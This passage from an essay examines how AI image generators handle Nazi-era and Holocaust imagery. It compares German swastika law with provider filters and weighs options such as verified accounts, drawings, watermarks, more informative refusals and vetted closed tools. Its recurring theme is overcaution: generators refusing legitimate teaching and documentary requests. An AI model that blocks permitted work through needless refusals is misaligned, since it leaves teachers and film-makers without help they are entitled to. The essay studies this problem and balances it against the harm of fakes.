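An image classifier could probably apply this test fairly well, because the picture contains all the relevant information. But the teacher's picture of a shopping street would fail. Its banners hang unchallenged, as they did in 1938, and a version with the swastikas crossed out would be useless for her lesson. She has to rely on the exception for teaching, which depends on what she does with the picture.

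Germany has also tried a blanket ban on these symbols in one medium, video games. Engelhard and Grashof (2018), in *Spruchpraxis der USK*, explain that games could not contain them in any context, although films could. For the German version of *Wolfenstein II*, a game about fighting Nazis, the makers replaced the swastika and removed Hitler's moustache, according to DW's *Germany lifts video game swastika ban*. The result resembles DALL-E's wreath. In August 2018 the authorities changed their interpretation of the law, which did not require parliament to rewrite the ban. The USK, which gives games their age ratings, could then begin to approve individual games with such symbols, as the industry association game (2018) announced.

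### What can a court check that a generator can't?

A court can consider how somebody used a picture, but a generator has to accept or refuse a request before anyone uses the result. In the 2007 case, a far-right group had added a slogan about marching on regardless to the figure with the bin. The BGH held that the new text reversed the meaning and made the group's version illegal. A generator asked to draw the original figure could not have taken into account a slogan that somebody added later.

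Captions also mattered in FSM's *Entscheidung Aktenzeichen NetzDG0142020* (2020), a decision by a German self-regulation panel. A woman had posted a swastika containing the logos of Google, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, with a one-word caption meaning "found online". She later explained in the comments that it was art and a criticism of Nazis. The panel refused her the exception, reasoning that casual viewers might never see the explanation, and that in any case it showed she was attacking the companies, not Nazism.

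Courts can also question the person, look for evidence of their motives and correct mistakes on appeal. An image generator has only the prompt, perhaps the earlier conversation, and whatever the provider knows about the account. It can't check the teacher's timetable to confirm that she is preparing a lesson.

This checking takes time. The FSM panel needed a week for one picture, and the punk seller waited about 19 months between the police search and his acquittal. Human judgement can also change. In 1970 the federal court refused to exempt piggy banks that an artist had painted with swastikas, but in 1974 it ruled in favour of the same objects.

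A provider can't closely review every prompt, but it could accept plausible historical requests, investigate complaints and suspend accounts that misuse the pictures. German law works in a similar order. A teacher can show a swastika in class without asking a court first, and the authorities look at the case only if someone objects. This approach would work badly for a fake that goes viral within an hour, so it suits a street scene with swastika banners better than an invented photograph of a massacre.

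The 2007 judgment is also somewhat encouraging for providers, because the court noted that the exception extends to printers who produce educational books for profit. An image generator is only analogous to a printer, since a printer can read the whole book and a generator may receive just one sentence. German law is also stricter than OpenAI's rules in one respect. The federal court once ruled against a toy maker who mass-produced accurate model warplanes with swastikas, a use that OpenAI might well consider neutral. A generator could therefore give a German user a picture that she can't lawfully publish.

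### Accounts for schools, museums and production companies

Verified access would let providers check who users are and rely less on guessing their intent. A school, museum or production company would prove its identity, perhaps through a contract or an official email domain, and accept conditions such as labelling its pictures. The provider would then relax particular filters for that institution's staff. OpenAI already applies stricter filters against extremist content to people it believes are under 18, so a teacher's demonstration might fail when her pupils try it on their own accounts.

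Accepting requests from verified accounts would probably help most for subjects where many requests are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator receives 1,000 requests for camp scenes, 150 of them malicious, and that each malicious picture does 10 units of harm while each benign one does 1 unit of good. If nobody switches tools, blocking everything prevents 1,500 units of harm but loses 850 units of good. If verified accounts make 300 of the benign requests and 5 of the malicious ones, accepting only their requests would restore 300 units of good and allow 50 units of harm, a net gain of 250 over blocking everything.

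That gain depends on keeping malicious users out of verified accounts. Staff can share passwords, thieves can steal accounts, and a denialist group can call itself a historical institute. If verified accounts made more than 30 of the malicious requests, the gain would disappear. Verification is also weak evidence of quality, since well-meaning curators produced the exhibition in Ashkelon.

The people left out would often be those who most need help. A large museum can negotiate a contract, but a freelance documentary maker may have no institution to support them, and a teacher might have to wait for her school's IT department. She could reword her prompt or find a photograph in less time than that.

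### Drawings instead of photographs

When a generator won't make a realistic picture, it could offer a drawing, map or diagram instead. OpenAI's 2025 policy drew a somewhat similar distinction, generally allowing violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts but aiming to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in some cases. For a lesson on trench warfare, a cutaway diagram might be more useful than a fake photograph.

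A drawing's main advantage is that it still looks like a drawing after someone copies it, crops it and removes the caption, so viewers are much less likely to mistake it for evidence. It can still show the wrong uniforms, and hateful cartoons do harm without being realistic. Someone could also upload the drawing to another tool and ask for a photographic version. Documentary makers who need realistic scenes would gain little from drawings, and they are probably the group most able to move to an open-weight model.

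### Compulsory marks of origin

Another option is to allow more pictures but put a provenance mark on each one. OpenAI already marks pictures from Images 2.5. The invisible watermark it uses, Google DeepMind's SynthID, also covers pictures people make through the API. Honest film-makers lose almost nothing, since the Archival Producers Alliance already asks for labels and records.

Provenance marks could make a looser filter safer if social media platforms read them and then labelled or removed the fakes. Suppose this halved the harm of each malicious camp scene in the example, from 10 units to 5. Blocking the whole subject would then be worthwhile only if more than one request in six was malicious, compared with one in eleven before. The halving is an illustration, not an estimate. OpenAI writes that there is "no single solution to provenance".

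A rule for hosted generators doesn't bind people who run a model at home, and a law that covered them would be hard to enforce. A mark also shows only that a machine made the picture, not whether details such as the trams are accurate.

### A more useful refusal

When Zweig's prompts failed, he had to change the words one at a time to find out why. A better refusal message would include the rule behind the refusal, whether a drawing would be acceptable, and links to photographs of the same place or event. That might solve the problem with the teacher's street in a minute. Adding this looks like a small technical step, since Images 2.0 can already search the web in its thinking mode.

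Makhortykh (2026) points out in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that links are easy to ignore when a chatbot has already answered the question. Links may work better after a tool refuses to make an image, because the user still has no picture. Makhortykh also warns that search engines don't necessarily favour heritage institutions, so a provider that only searched the web could send a teacher to a site full of fakes. The provider would need a list of trusted archives and someone to maintain it.

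Naming the rule also helps people who want to evade it. The provider could limit this by naming the policy without revealing which words or visual details triggered the filter. To test whether the links keep people away from open-weight models, the provider could show the links to a random half of refused users and later ask both halves what they did next.

### Closed systems built on vetted sources

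Some organisations have built their own tools for Holocaust education. In February 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) launched ADL Ora, a free chat assistant for teachers in American primary and secondary schools (ADL, 2026). It draws on ADL's teaching materials and doesn't search the internet. Teachers can ask it for lesson plans, background information or advice on difficult questions. ADL says students and anyone under 18 should not use it, and still advises teachers to review its answers carefully.

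In *ADL’s version of Ai helpful in classrooms*, Acosta (2026) asked both Ora and ChatGPT for a 30-minute presentation for pupils after antisemitic graffiti had appeared at a school. ChatGPT produced a more detailed, slide-by-slide plan, while Ora gave a shorter outline that left more to the teacher. Both responses raised the question of whether showing antisemitic images would do enough good to justify the harm. This was one person's trial of one task, but it suggests that a closed system doesn't automatically give better advice. Its advantage is that the teacher knows where the material came from, although one organisation selected all of it.

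Dimensions in Testimony, from the USC Shoah Foundation, lets people hold a kind of conversation with a Holocaust survivor through recorded answers. An interviewer asks the survivor about 1,000 questions and records each answer as a separate video clip. The software turns a visitor's question into search terms and plays the clip that fits best. Foundation staff review the logs and correct poor matches. Computer Weekly calls the system generative, but Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, describes it as non-generative, which fits how it works. Because it only plays recorded clips, it can give the wrong answer but can't invent testimony.

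The system runs in over a dozen museums, and schools can reach two of the interviews through the foundation's teaching website. Recording more is slow and takes a lot of staff time. During the pandemic, the foundation reported that it had no capacity for new ones.

Neither tool solves the problem of refused images. Dimensions in Testimony plays existing recordings, and ADL lists planning and teaching as uses for Ora, not making images. Ora might help the teacher decide that she doesn't need a generated image of a street, or it might suggest a photograph. A film-maker with 60 scenes to illustrate would get nothing she could put on screen, though she might get ideas for research.

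### Who would work out a middle ground?

Richardson-Walden wants to work out a middle ground with companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google that would stop misinformation about the Holocaust without banning the subject. Her lab offers technology companies free advice. She told Computer Weekly that companies that look into the subject soon discover how complex and political it is.

She also calls on memorial institutions to act, saying that very few archives, museums and memorial sites have a clear strategy for digitising their collections and that many digitise material only for particular exhibitions. Without correct, standardised descriptions, AI developers and teachers can't make much use of the scans.

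Makhortykh's essay, published in August 2026, makes a similar case. He wants concern about distorted history to lead to better safeguards, new regulation or teaching people to judge historical evidence. He argues that memorial institutions could guide all three if they are willing and able to work with others. He also reports that 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans in a survey of about 1,000 people per country said they had used AI chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. The survey was about chatbots, not image generators, but it gives Richardson-Walden's worry about invisibility a firmer basis than it had in 2024.

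Both writers say more about who should talk to whom than about what a filter should allow. Historians could probably contribute most to such a meeting by bringing test prompts, sorted into those for pictures a generator should draw, pictures it should draw only as illustrations, and pictures it should refuse. They would disagree about some prompts, and a provider would learn a lot from those disagreements. They could then review a sample of real refusals every few months. A small memorial with two employees couldn't do this for free, so providers would have to pay for the work and include historians who disagree with them.

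### Should there be any generated atrocity pictures?

A different view is that almost no atrocity pictures should be generated. The ADL course that Acosta took tells teachers not to ask AI to recreate atrocities that nobody photographed or filmed, because people can mistake the results for primary sources. Keck also advises against using diffusion models for Holocaust visuals. If this view is right, a teacher loses almost nothing of value when a tool refuses, and verified accounts would mostly help respectable institutions make pictures they shouldn't make.

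This view is persuasive for photorealistic scenes of real victims. A photograph has authority because a camera was there, and a generated scene looks just as authoritative even though no camera recorded it. The lack of photographs can also be part of the lesson, since the perpetrators often made sure that no one took any.

The ADL rule is less persuasive when applied to every medium and every atrocity. Makhortykh counts *Pedanterie – the Auschwitz Laundry*, a project from a German film university, among the promising uses of AI-generated historical material. Exhibit A-i also showed places closed to cameras, but the refugees were alive to correct the pictures, and most victims of the Holocaust are not. A street with banners isn't an atrocity scene, so someone who fully accepts the ADL rule can still want ChatGPT to draw it.

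People who want almost no generated images in historical work see better access to archives as the remedy: more scanning, accurate captions, search tools that a teacher can use in ten minutes, and licences that a small production can afford. Better access would also help people who do generate scenes, because they need real photographs to check their images against. Where no photographs exist, archives can still offer testimony, maps, letters and drawings by people who were there.
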